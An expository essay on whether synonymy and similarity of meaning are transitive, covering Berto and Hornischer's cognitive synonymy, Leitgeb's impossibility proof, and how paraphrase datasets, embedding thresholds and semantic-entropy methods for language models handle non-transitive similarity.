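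The third argument is about provisional conclusions. A sentence A cognitively entails a sentence B, written A ⇝ B, if a person who supposes or learns A concludes B. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but withdraw this conclusion if they then hear that Tweety is a penguin. Two sentences are cognitive synonyms if each cognitively entails the other. Berto and Hornischer use three rules from the logic of provisional reasoning.

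- Cautious monotonicity: if A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then (A and B) ⇝ C. Adding one conclusion of A to A doesn't upset the others.
- Cut: if (A and B) ⇝ C and A ⇝ B, then A ⇝ C. We can leave out an extra assumption if A leads to it anyway.
- Commutativity: if (A and B) ⇝ C, then (B and A) ⇝ C. The order of the two assumptions makes no difference.

Suppose that A and B are cognitive synonyms, and so are B and C. The rules then show that A ⇝ C.

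1. B ⇝ A and B ⇝ C, so (B and A) ⇝ C by cautious monotonicity.
2. (A and B) ⇝ C by commutativity.
3. A ⇝ B, so A ⇝ C by cut.

The same steps with A and C exchanged show that C ⇝ A, so A and C are synonyms.

Cut is the rule to doubt if people have limited time and attention. Let A, B and C be equations 1, 2 and 3. In the first two steps, somebody who concludes equation 3 still has equation 2 among the assumptions. Cut removes equation 2, as if reaching it from equation 1 took no effort. This is harmless once, but repeating the argument removes all the intermediate equations, so equation 5 follows immediately from equation 1. Van Rooij's logic blocks a similar kind of chaining.

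### Selected worlds and subject matter

Since there are reasons on both sides, Berto and Hornischer wanted to show that the idea of cognitive synonymy is at least consistent. In their formal model, supposing a sentence selects the possible worlds that a person then considers, and the sentence must be true in all of them. A ⇝ B holds under two conditions.

- B is true in every world that A selects.
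- The subject matter of B is part of the subject matter of A.

The second condition is there because people can't draw conclusions about things they have no concept of. In the seventeenth century, William III of England may have believed that England could avoid war with France. He could not have concluded that either England could avoid war with France or France could develop nuclear weapons, although this is true whenever his belief is. Two synonyms must each include the other's subject matter, so their subject matter is the same. Having the same subject matter is another case of F(x) = F(y), so when transitivity fails in this model, the cause must be the choice of worlds.

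Berto and Hornischer prove that synonymy can fail to be transitive, using a model with one subject and one world. In that world, sentences p and q are true and r is false. Only p selects a world. So p entails q, because q is true in the world that p selects. The sentence q entails both p and r, and r entails q, because q and r select no worlds in which these entailments could fail. But p does not entail r, because r is false in the world that p selects. So p and q are synonyms, and q and r are synonyms, but p and r are not.

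This proves the point, but the model is strange, because a person who supposes q considers no worlds and so accepts every conclusion, including that q is false. A model with two worlds, an autumn day and a winter day, avoids this. Its sentences are three remarks about the temperature outside.

| Remark | Autumn day | Winter day | Day the person pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is chilly | true | true | autumn |
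| It is cold | true | true | winter |
| It is freezing | false | true | winter |

A person who supposes that it is chilly pictures an autumn day, which is also cold. If she supposes that it is cold or that it is freezing, she pictures a winter day, which is chilly, cold and freezing. *Chilly* and *cold* are therefore synonyms for her, as are *cold* and *freezing*. But *chilly* does not entail *freezing*, because the autumn day is not freezing.

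A condition called Uniformity rules this out. Under it, if B is true in every world that A selects, and A is true in every world that B selects, then A and B select the same worlds. The person in the example violates it, because *chilly* and *cold* are each true on the day that the other brings to mind, but they bring different days to mind. If both words made her picture the winter day, *chilly* and *freezing* would be synonyms too. If both made her picture the autumn day, *cold* would no longer entail *freezing*, and the chain would break between those two words.

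Under Uniformity, two sentences are cognitive synonyms exactly when they select the same worlds and have the same subject matter, so synonymy is transitive. A person would satisfy Uniformity if she ranked all worlds in a single order, for instance from most to least normal, and always considered the highest-ranked worlds in which a sentence is true. The autumn day and the winter day are each chilly and cold, so whichever ranked higher would come to mind for both remarks.

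Berto and Hornischer connect transitivity with a uniform and stable way of thinking, and its failure with sensitivity to context and wording, but they don't choose between the two versions. In the version without transitivity, they also have to accept that replacing the parts of an "and" sentence with synonyms can produce a sentence that isn't synonymous with the original, which agrees with Leitgeb's theorem about similarity of meaning.

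The model fits the weather example better than the equations. In the model, two sentences that have the same subject matter and are true in the same worlds are always synonyms, because every world that either sentence selects makes both true. Berto and Hornischer deny this, but in their counterexample a sentence selects a world in which it is false, which their own rules forbid. Equations 1 and 5 are true in the same possible worlds, so they could fail to be synonyms only if they differed in subject matter. But then some neighbouring pair would also differ in subject matter, and that pair would not be synonyms.

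The remaining possibility is that people consider impossible worlds, including one where equation 1 is true and equation 5 is false. One of the four steps there must lead from a true equation to a false one. Somebody who finds each step obvious would have to overlook that failure when going from equation 1 to equation 5, but rule it out when considering that step alone.

Berto and Hornischer have another explanation of intransitivity that fits the equations better. A person may have stored the rules "if A, then B, and vice versa" and "if B, then C, and vice versa" without yet making the effort to combine them. A student who has checked the four steps separately is in this position. Once she has worked through the whole sequence and remembers the result, equations 1 and 5 may become synonyms for her, as they already are for her teacher.

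### Checking each step in one direction

Anyone who thinks that cognitive synonymy is transitive has to explain why dead parrot series seem to show otherwise. Berto and Hornischer conjecture that readers check each step in only one direction. People read the sentences in order, so they may notice that each one obviously entails the next without asking whether the next also entails the one before. They would then mistake a series of one-way entailments for synonymies.

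One-way entailment need not be transitive even under Uniformity. If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird, and if Tweety is a bird, Tweety presumably flies, but it doesn't follow that if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety flies. A thinker who selects worlds uniformly could therefore accept every step in a series without accepting that its first sentence entails its last.

Berto and Hornischer say the conjecture might be testable, but they did not test it. The conjecture fits the drug company's chain well. If the drug cured almost all patients, it cured most of them, and if it cured most, it cured many, but neither inference works in reverse. A reader going down the list might approve every step for this reason. One test would be to show some readers each pair in the original order and others the same pairs reversed. If the conjecture is right, the second group should reject more steps.

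The equations are a harder case for it, because each step is about as easy backwards as forwards. Expanding the brackets in equation 5 gives equation 4, and undoing the other steps takes only ordinary arithmetic. A student who checked every step in both directions would still not see at a glance that equations 1 and 5 are equivalent.

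## Leitgeb's proof about similarity of meaning

Exact synonyms are so rare that some philosophers have given up sameness of meaning and hold that there are only degrees of similarity. Nelson Goodman defended this view in 1949. The words *unicorn* and *centaur* apply to the same things, since neither applies to anything, but a unicorn picture is not a centaur picture. Goodman counted two words as having the same meaning only if compounds like these also apply to the same things, and he argued that any two different words have some compounds that don't. Paul Churchland came to a similar view, drawing on neuroscience. He treats concepts as points in a space of possible brain activity, and two concepts are similar if their points are close together.

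If Goodman and Churchland are right, similarity of meaning has to replace sameness of meaning entirely. In 2008, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb tested this idea with five assumptions about similarity of meaning. Each looks reasonable by itself, but he proved that they cannot all be true.

### Similar parts and similar wholes

Sameness of meaning is supposed to help explain how we understand sentences we have never heard before. The usual explanation is compositionality, which Pelletier, in *The Principle of Semantic Compositionality*, defines as the principle that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. If two parts have exactly the same meaning, swapping one for the other cannot change the meaning of anything built from them, because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, later rules operate only on the shared meaning.

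Anyone who replaces sameness of meaning with similarity needs a corresponding principle that similar parts make similar wholes. Fodor and Lepore (1999) use translation to show why in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, a reply to Churchland. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translation manual must consist of a finite list of word pairs and some rules for combining them. If the paired words are only similar in meaning, the translated sentences will be similar to the originals only if the rules preserve similarity.

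Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity can get lost when a part goes into a whole. They start with *cat*, which is similar to part of "The leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "The explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But *cat* is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion. This is a good example of similarity failing to be transitive, but not of similarity getting lost when a part goes into a whole, because the sentence about the explosion does not contain the one about the leopard. Leitgeb's proof is a better argument for their conclusion.

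### The five assumptions

A ≈ B means "A is similar in meaning to B", ¬A means "not A", A ∧ B means "A and B", and A ∨ B means "A or B". A tautology is a sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its parts, such as "It is raining or it is not raining". A contradiction, such as "It is raining and it is not raining", is always false. Berto and Hornischer state Leitgeb's assumptions as follows.

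- **Similarity:** A ≈ A, and if A ≈ B, then B ≈ A. In other words, ≈ is a tolerance relation, as closeness in meaning seems to be.
- **Connectedness:** Any two sentences A and B are the ends of some chain A ≈ … ≈ B. The chain may be very long, like those that lead from a word to its opposite in a dictionary.
- **Non-triviality:** No tautology is similar to a contradiction. No two sentences could differ more in content.
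- **Closure:** If A and B are sentences, so are ¬A, A ∧ B and A ∨ B. We can always put "not" before a sentence or join two sentences with "and" or "or".
- **Compositionality:** If A ≈ B and C ≈ D, then ¬A ≈ ¬B, A ∧ C ≈ B ∧ D, and A ∨ C ≈ B ∨ D. This would be obvious if ≈ meant sameness of meaning, and it is the principle about similar parts and similar wholes.

The list does not include transitivity, so the assumptions seem to leave room for a relation like the coffee drinker's indifference.

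### The proof

As Berto and Hornischer outline the proof, Leitgeb takes a chain from a tautology to a contradiction and repeatedly shortens it. A convenient tool for this is the exclusive "or", written A ⊕ B, which means that exactly one of A and B is true and is defined as (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B). Since ⊕ is built from "and", "or" and "not", compositionality covers it too, so if A ≈ B and C ≈ D, then A ⊕ C ≈ B ⊕ D.

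Combining A with B in this way twice gives back the truth value of A.

| A | B | A ⊕ B | (A ⊕ B) ⊕ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false |

The last column matches the first, so (A ⊕ B) ⊕ B is logically equivalent to A. So is (B ⊕ A) ⊕ B, because order makes no difference to ⊕. The proof then goes as follows.

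1. By closure there are a tautology and a contradiction, and by connectedness there is a chain A₁ ≈ A₂ ≈ … ≈ Aₙ from the first to the second. By non-triviality, the chain has at least three sentences.
2. Since A₁ ≈ A₂ and A₂ ≈ A₃, compositionality gives A₁ ⊕ A₂ ≈ A₂ ⊕ A₃.
3. Since A₂ ≈ A₂, compositionality also gives (A₁ ⊕ A₂) ⊕ A₂ ≈ (A₂ ⊕ A₃) ⊕ A₂. The left side is equivalent to A₁ and the right side to A₃.
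4. Rewrite each later sentence Aₖ as (A₂ ⊕ Aₖ) ⊕ A₂, which is equivalent to Aₖ. By compositionality, neighbours are still similar after the rewriting.
5. The result is a chain with one sentence fewer. It still runs from a tautology to a contradiction, because anything equivalent to a tautology is a tautology, and likewise for contradictions.
6. Repeat this until only two sentences are left. They are a tautology and a contradiction, and they are similar, which non-triviality forbids.

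The proof never assumes that equivalent sentences are similar in meaning, so step 5 holds even if equivalent sentences, like the first and last of the five equations, can differ in meaning. It only needs the rewritten sentences at the ends to be a tautology and a contradiction. Concepts that distinguish between necessarily equivalent contents are called hyperintensional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021), and similarity of meaning may well be one of them.

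The sentences do become very long. Written out with "and", "or" and "not", each new sentence contains ten old ones, so the last two sentences in a chain of eight each have a million parts. Someone could reply that judgments of similarity don't extend to sentences that nobody could read.

There is also a shorter argument. If Aₖ ≈ Aₖ₊₁, compositionality makes "Aₖ and not Aₖ₊₁" similar to the contradiction "Aₖ and not Aₖ". Joining the sentences "Aₖ and not Aₖ₊₁" for every step of the chain with "or" gives a sentence meaning that the chain goes from a true sentence to a false one at some step. This has to be true, since the chain starts with a tautology and ends with a contradiction. But by compositionality it is similar to a disjunction of contradictions, which is itself a contradiction. For a chain of eight sentences, each of the two joined sentences has only 14 parts.

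This route also works with ordinary sentences. "At least 100 of the 200 patients recovered" is very close in meaning to "At least 101 of the 200 patients recovered". If the two are similar, then by compositionality "At least 100 patients recovered, but not at least 101" is similar to "At least 100 patients recovered, but not at least 100". The first means that exactly 100 patients recovered, which could be true, and the second is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every number from 1 to 199. Joining the results with "or" makes "Between 1 and 199 patients recovered" similar to a contradiction.

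### Giving up connectedness

One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that chains of similar sentences connect every pair of sentences. For example, chains might link only sentences about the same thing. But this restriction would still allow a chain from "It is raining or it is not raining" to "It is raining and it is not raining", because both are about rain.

A stricter rule, that only contradictions are similar to contradictions, would make only logically equivalent sentences similar. If A ≈ B, then A ⊕ B ≈ B ⊕ B by compositionality, and B ⊕ B is a contradiction. Under the stricter rule, A ⊕ B would also have to be a contradiction, so A and B could never differ in truth value. "The manager was unhappy" would then not be similar to "The manager was annoyed".

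Berto and Hornischer point out that the argument could in any case be applied to a connected part of the language. The shortening in steps 2 to 4 works for any chain, whichever sentences it starts and ends with. If a chain leads from "The towel is damp" to "The towel is soaked", some sentence equivalent to the first must be similar to some sentence equivalent to the second. If replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one also never changes which sentences it is similar to, then similarity is transitive.

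Some relations meet the other four assumptions, such as "equivalent given what zoologists know", which links "Groundhogs are rodents" to "Woodchucks are rodents". But this is an equivalence relation, so it is no use for describing words that are merely close in meaning.

### Limiting compositionality

Leitgeb concluded that either there is no theoretically useful notion of similarity of meaning, or the usual view of compositionality has to change significantly. In the first case, Goodman and Churchland cannot replace sameness of meaning with similarity.

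The second option need not mean giving up Pelletier's principle. The principle requires the meanings of the parts to determine the meaning of the whole, but it does not require small differences between parts to produce only small differences between wholes. Similarly, when a number is rounded to the nearest whole number, the input determines the result, but 2.49 rounds to 2 and 2.51 rounds to 3, so inputs that differ by 0.02 can give results that differ by 1.

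The drug trial is a model in which the usual principle holds and Leitgeb's stronger assumption fails. With 200 patients, there are 201 possible numbers of recoveries, from 0 to 200. In this model, the meaning of a sentence about this number is the set of outcomes that make it true, and two sentences are similar if their truth values differ for at most one outcome. Every sentence is similar to itself, and the relation is symmetric. It is also connected, because we can get from any sentence to any other by changing the truth value for one outcome at a time. A tautology and a contradiction differ on all 201 outcomes, so they are not similar.

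In this model, two similar sentences stay similar when both are negated, or when each is joined to the same third sentence with "and" or "or". Compositionality fails only when both parts change. For example, "At least 50 patients recovered" is similar to "At least 51 patients recovered", and "At most 150 patients recovered" is similar to "At most 149 patients recovered". But "Between 50 and 150 patients recovered" is not similar to "Between 51 and 149 patients recovered", because their truth values differ for two outcomes, 50 and 150.

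Berto and Hornischer, whose model can also give up compositionality, suggest that people may have only a partial grasp of what the sentences mean.

This way out is easier for people who keep exact meanings alongside similarity. In the trial model, two sentences have the same meaning if they are true for the same outcomes, and similarity is secondary. Goodman and Churchland wanted to use similarity alone. If no two expressions ever have the same meaning, Pelletier's principle doesn't determine what happens when one replaces another.

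### Letting the differences add up

Instead of asking whether two sentences are similar, we can ask how far apart they are. In the trial model, let d(A, B) be the number of outcomes for which A and B differ in truth value. Then:

- d(¬A, ¬B) = d(A, B)
- d(A ∧ C, B ∧ D) ≤ d(A, B) + d(C, D)

The second rule also holds for ∨ and ⊕. It replaces compositionality with the weaker claim that the difference between two wholes is at most the sum of the differences between their parts.

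The proof no longer leads to a contradiction. Suppose neighboring sentences in the chain are at most ε apart. Step 3 of the proof compares (A₁ ⊕ A₂) ⊕ A₂ with (A₂ ⊕ A₃) ⊕ A₂, which can be up to 2ε apart because both A₁ and A₂ have changed. The later links stay at ε. The first link can reach 3ε after another round and (n − 1)ε when only two sentences remain. The chain gets shorter, but the tautology stays as far from the contradiction as it was at the start.

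For example, if there are 200 patients, the sentences "At least 0 patients recovered", "At least 1 patient recovered", and so on up to "At least 201 patients recovered" form a chain of 202 sentences. The first must be true and the last must be false. Each step changes the truth value for one outcome, so the bound is 201 × 1 = 201, which is the distance between a tautology and a contradiction.

For meanings in general, though, distance is hard to define. Counting outcomes measures only differences in truth, so it puts *skinny* and *slim* at distance zero if they apply to the same people, even though one is an insult and the other a compliment. A fuller measure would have to combine differences in truth, attitude, formality and so on. *Trouble with Overall Similarity* argues that things can be more or less alike in each respect, but that there is no good way to combine these into one overall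 similarity.

Some contexts, such as after the verb *wants*, also magnify differences in meaning, so that two sentences can differ more than their parts do. Fodor and Lepore note that manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to diamonds as they can, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation at all. "She was looking at a diamond" and "She was looking at an imitation diamond" may be close enough for most purposes, while "She wants a diamond" and "She wants an imitation diamond" describe desires that lead to different purchases.

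### Giving up classical logic

Leitgeb's assumptions rely on classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. If truth comes in degrees, similarity can be compositional without being transitive. Suppose "not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Suppose also that two sentences are similar if their values differ by at most 0.14. Replacing every part of a compound with a similar part then changes the value of the whole by at most 0.14, however many parts there are.

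The proof can be applied to the eight rewordings of the drug company's claim, whose degrees of sameness with the first sentence fell from 1 to 0.02 in steps of 0.14. In classical logic, if the first rewording means the same as the original and the last does not, the meaning must stop being the same at some step. Under the rules above, this statement has a value of only 0.56. Its counterpart in the shorter route, the string of contradictions, has a value of 0.44, so neither is wholly true or wholly false.

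However, non-triviality fails for borderline cases under these rules. If "The towel is damp" has a value of 0.5, then so do "The towel is damp or not damp" and "The towel is damp and not damp". Some degree theorists accept this, while others consider it a reason to reject the rules.

### From sentences to texts

In everyday speech, "and" and "not" do not always follow the truth tables. Berto and Hornischer contrast "Lucy went to the hospital and got sick" with "Lucy got sick and went to the hospital", where the order suggests which event came first. *Hyperintensionality and Synonymy* (Hornischer, 2017) gives the example of calling a woman "not not friendly", which seems to mean something short of friendly. These examples do not seriously threaten the proof, since anyone can decide to use the words in their logical senses.

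A more serious mismatch is that compositionality treats similarity between parts as fixed, whatever surrounds them. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the rest of the sentence shows that *crane* means a machine, not a bird. *Hoist* could replace it there, but not in a sentence about a crane catching a fish. Surrounding words can also change the effect of a replacement, as they did with *cautious* in the job reference.

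The theorem also depends on "not". Without it, similar parts can always make similar wholes. For example, take the numbers 1 to 4, call two numbers near if they differ by at most 1, and let "and" pick the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger. Replacing the two numbers being combined with near ones then always gives a near result, even though nearness is not transitive. So a text that only lists claims does not by itself lead to Leitgeb's contradiction.

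However, most texts contain *not*, *without*, *unless* or *rather than*, which can turn a small difference in meaning into the whole point of a sentence. Someone might write in a reference, "She is careful but not cautious." If *careful* can replace *cautious* wherever it appears, the sentence becomes "She is careful but not careful," which is a contradiction.

Leitgeb's theorem matters for Arbib's first rule for strings, which compares them symbol by symbol. Applied to near-synonyms, the rule is a form of compositionality, and word-by-word perturbation sets rely on it when every combination of replacements keeps the original text's label. The theorem rules out a general principle that would make checking the combinations unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that any particular combination changes the meaning much. Even if differences at worst add up, the bound on the total grows with every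 replacement, as it does with every step of a chain. If some contexts magnify differences, that bound can fail too.

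## Duplicate questions, paraphrases and degrees of similarity

People on the question-and-answer website Quora often ask the same question in different words. To help researchers build programs that detect the repeats, the company published about 400,000 pairs of questions, each labelled "duplicate" or "not duplicate". Two questions are duplicates if the same answer would do for both. People judged each pair separately, so the labels need not be transitive, and anyone who uses them has to decide whether to assume that they are.

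*A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (Shakeel, Karim and Khan, 2019) uses this assumption to get more training data without paying for more labels, and gives an example with three questions.

- How can I lose weight quickly?
- How can I lose weight fast?
- What are the ways to lose weight as soon as possible?

If the data list questions A and B as duplicates, and also B and C, the procedure adds A and C as a duplicate pair. On the Quora data it does this for any two questions connected by a chain of duplicates, which gives the transitive closure.

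The procedure also infers new non-duplicate pairs. If A is not a duplicate of B, and B is a duplicate of C, it concludes that A is not a duplicate of C. This step depends on transitivity too, and can fail without it. For example, if two numbers are near when they differ by at most 1, then 1 is not near 3, and 3 is near 2, but 1 is near 2.

The table shows how many paraphrase pairs the closure produced in three collections. Shakeel and colleagues count each pair in both orders, so the figures in the last column are half of theirs.

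| Collection | Pairs that people labelled as paraphrases | Pairs after transitive closure |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 139,306 | 223,689 |
| Sentences from news articles | 2,753 | 2,937 |
| Tweets | 3,996 | 47,361 |

The news sentences rarely appear in more than one pair, so they form few chains. The tweets form many, and pairing every two tweets linked by a chain gives almost 12 times as many pairs as people had approved. Allowing only one intermediate tweet gives 15,369 pairs. Shakeel and colleagues examined the inferred pairs of tweets and found that the meaning tends to change along the chain.

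The extra pairs had mixed effects on the program that Shakeel and colleagues trained to recognise paraphrases. With every Quora pair listed in both orders, it was right on 89.6 per cent of 10,000 test pairs, and the closure raised this to 90.0 per cent, or 40 more pairs. The best combination of steps reached 90.3 per cent, but adding the inferred non-duplicates reduced this to 89.9. They attribute the drop to wrong labels, which the procedure spread to other pairs. For example, somebody had marked "Is there a way to hack Facebook account?" and "How can I hack Facebook?" as different, so the procedure marked every paraphrase of one as different from every paraphrase of the other.

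On the tweets, training on the original labels alone gave their best F1 score, 75.4. A score of 100 would mean that the program found every paraphrase and raised no false alarms. Listing the pairs in both orders lowered the score to 69.1, and adding the closure lowered it to 63.8. The closure did help a version of the program that lacked hand-designed features such as the number of shared words, raising its score from 29.4 to 62.5.

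### Ninety labels that broke the rule

The closure sometimes infers that two questions are duplicates when a person has labelled them "not duplicate". Shakeel and colleagues found 214 such conflicts in their Quora training data and resolved them in favour of the inferred label. The number is small partly because a conflict can arise only where somebody has judged the pair, and people had judged almost none of the 84,383 pairs that the closure added. It is therefore not a count of wrongly inferred pairs, and Shakeel and colleagues left studying such errors to later work.

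Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, applied the same closure to the Quora data and explicitly treated paraphrase as an equality relation. They borrowed a test from balance theory in social psychology, which holds that a friend of a friend should also be a friend. By this test, if a chain of duplicates connects two questions, a "not duplicate" label between them must be a mistake. They found 90 such labels and changed them all to "duplicate".

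Their appendix lists the 90 pairs. Some labels were clearly mistakes, such as the one for two questions about the sun's color that differ only in the spelling *color* or *colour*. But on a plain reading, the two questions ask different things in at least 20 of the pairs, including these.

- "Can hamsters eat carrot?" and "Can hamsters eat honey?"
- "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?"
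- "Could the U.S. take over the world?" and "How could the U.S. take over the world?"
- "What superpower would you like to have?" and "What superpower would you not want, and why?"

In these cases the person who judged the pair was right, and the correction made the data worse.

Chen and colleagues report that the changes still helped. They trained BERT on the original data and on a version with the inferred pairs, which was 60.7 per cent larger. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 90.35 to 90.61 per cent, and to 90.96 when they also flipped the conflicting labels. On a test set that they had enlarged in the same way, it rose from 89.72 to 94.21 per cent. But the labels in the enlarged test set come from the same closure, so a model can gain points by learning to label the two ends of a chain as duplicates even when they are not. The gain of about 0.6 points on labels that people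 supplied is better evidence that the changes helped.

### Quasi-paraphrases

In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy give the strict definition that Chen and colleagues cite, in which paraphrases convey the same meaning in different forms. They also describe a looser notion, the quasi-paraphrase, which conveys approximately the same meaning in different words, and list 25 types of rewording that produce one. In *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), Zhou, Qiu and colleagues adopt the looser notion and combine this list with another to get 24 types, four of which change the meaning.

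| Type | Example | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Converse | "I bought a plane ticket online" becomes "A plane ticket was sold to me online" | The viewpoint moves from the buyer to the seller. |
| Device for its user | "That driver is speeding" becomes "That car is speeding" | The person responsible drops out. |
| Specific for general | A claim about all spoken languages becomes a claim about English | The second claim covers much less. |
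| Entailment | A company "bought" its competitors becomes a company "intends to buy" them | A finished deal becomes a plan. |

Some of these are hardly paraphrases, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the definition may still be ambiguous. But even the milder types can form a chain, such as this one about a road accident.

1. A driver hit a cyclist.
2. A car hit a cyclist.
3. A vehicle hit a cyclist.
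4. A cyclist collided with a vehicle.

The first step replaces the user with the device, the second replaces a specific word with a general one, and the third replaces *hit* with its converse. Sentence 4 would still be true if the cyclist had ridden into a parked van.

### Scores from 0 to 5

Judges can rate how similar two sentences are instead of labelling the pair "paraphrase" or "not paraphrase". In research competitions on semantic textual similarity that began in 2012, people scored sentence pairs from 0 to 5.

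- 5: the sentences mean the same thing.
- 4: they are mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ.
- 3: they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing.
- 2: they are not equivalent but share some details.
- 1: they are not equivalent but have the same topic.
- 0: they have different topics.

A judge could reasonably give 4 to each neighbouring pair in the cyclist chain and 3 to the pair made up of the first and last sentences, because who hit whom is important information. These scores are consistent.

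A program that deletes duplicates must turn the scores back into a yes-or-no relation. Suppose it treats any pair that scores at least 4 as equivalent. This is a tolerance relation, like the coffee drinker's indifference, because every sentence scores 5 with itself and the order of a pair should not matter. It need not be transitive, because several unimportant details can add up to an important one.

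Leaving out the doubtful cases does not solve this. The tweet collection had a third label, "debatable", for 1,533 training pairs, and Shakeel and colleagues ignored those pairs, as earlier researchers had. The closure still grew almost twelvefold, because steps that are each clearly small can still form a long chain.

### Four steps of 26 degrees

Computers usually score similarity using embeddings, which are like word vectors but can represent whole texts. We can picture each embedding as an arrow in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

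Suppose a program counts two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9, which means the angle between their arrows is at most 25.8 degrees. Angles between arrows obey the triangle inequality, so a chain of n steps can turn the arrow by at most n times 25.8 degrees. The second and third columns of the table show this worst case.

| Steps | Largest angle from the start | Cosine at that angle | Cosine if each step is sideways |
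|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8° | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51.7° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 77.5° | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 103.4° | −0.23 | 0.66 |

After four steps the similarity can be negative, and after seven the arrow can point in the opposite direction.

People often use 1 minus the cosine as a "cosine distance", but it does not obey the triangle inequality. Two steps of 0.1 can lead to a distance of 0.38, almost twice their sum. The bound from the coffee example therefore holds for angles but not for cosine distance.

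In the worst case, every step turns the arrow in the same direction, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has many other directions to turn in. If each step is at right angles to the line back to the start, the cosines multiply, so four steps give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66 (last column). A chain of unrelated changes will probably be closer to this than to the worst case.

How well the similarity between two vectors reflects meaning depends on the encoder that produced them. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers to questions and changed only the key fact in each, for example replacing *Paris* with *Madrid* in a sentence about the capital of France. A general-purpose encoder gave the original and altered answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, a pair with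 this average similarity would count as equivalent after a single edit, even though the answers contradict each other.

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgments of similarity do not behave like distances. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If similarity were closeness between points, Jamaica and Russia could not be very far apart, because both are close to Cuba.

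With the threshold of 0.9, for example, an embedding that places Cuba within 26 degrees of both Jamaica and Russia must place those two within 52 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.62. It has to make Jamaica and Russia fairly similar or make Cuba less similar to one of them. Neither matches people's judgments, because people compare Cuba with Jamaica by location and with Russia by politics. The chain from *weightless* through *light* to *pale* breaks the triangle inequality for a similar reason, although *light* changes sense along the chain and *Cuba* has only one sense.

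Similarity judgments have no fixed zero, so the example does not strictly refute the inequality. Distances of 2, 2 and 9 violate it, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it. Adding the constant makes the bound less useful, though, because every step now counts as long.

Tversky also found that similarity depends on the order of comparison. Most people he asked preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". People usually put the less prominent country first, just as we say that an ellipse is like a circle rather than that a circle is like an ellipse. In his account, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. But the features found only in the thing being compared count for more than those found only in the thing it is compared to.

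Similarity between texts of different lengths could depend on the direction of comparison. Suppose a short text has two features, and a longer one has the same two and three more. The similarity of text A to text B is the number of features they share, minus 0.5 for each feature only A has and 0.1 for each feature only B has. The short text's similarity to the long one is then 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, but the long one's similarity to the short one is only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the short text counts as similar to the long one but not the reverse, so the relation is not symmetric and therefore not even a tolerance relation. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce such judgments, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either order.

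### Sorting a model's answers

Language models often word the same answer differently each time they are asked a question, and sometimes they give a different answer. A change in the answer itself is a warning sign that the model may be making things up. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposes a three-step method, called semantic entropy, to measure this kind of variation.

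1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities p of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

Entropy is 0 if there is only one group and grows as the probability spreads over more groups. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

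Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as meaning the same if each entails the other, given the question, and they use a smaller program to judge this. Logical entailment is transitive, so mutual entailment should be an equivalence relation. The method relies on this to save work, comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, always using the first member.

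The program was right on 92.7 per cent of 300 answers to trivia questions that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand. They acknowledge in an appendix that it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the relation is not strictly transitive and the groups may depend on the order of the comparisons. They add that the matches usually looked clear-cut, so this caused no noticeable problem.

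Suppose that B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match. If A comes first, B joins its group, and C starts a new one because the method compares it only with A. If B comes first, all three end up in one group. When the three answers are equally probable, the entropy is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second. But comparing each answer with a group's first member limits drift. Every member matches the first, so any two are at most two steps apart, whereas a transitive closure has no such limit.

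Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on claims from short biographies, using a looser rule in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule is useful where one answer is just more precise. On another task, the stricter rule had treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers for the launch date of a television service, and so had wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

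But the looser rule is not transitive even if every entailment judgment is correct. "In 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 3 March 1998", because each date entails the year, but the two dates contradict each other. If "in 1998" comes first, all three answers still go into one group and the entropy is 0.

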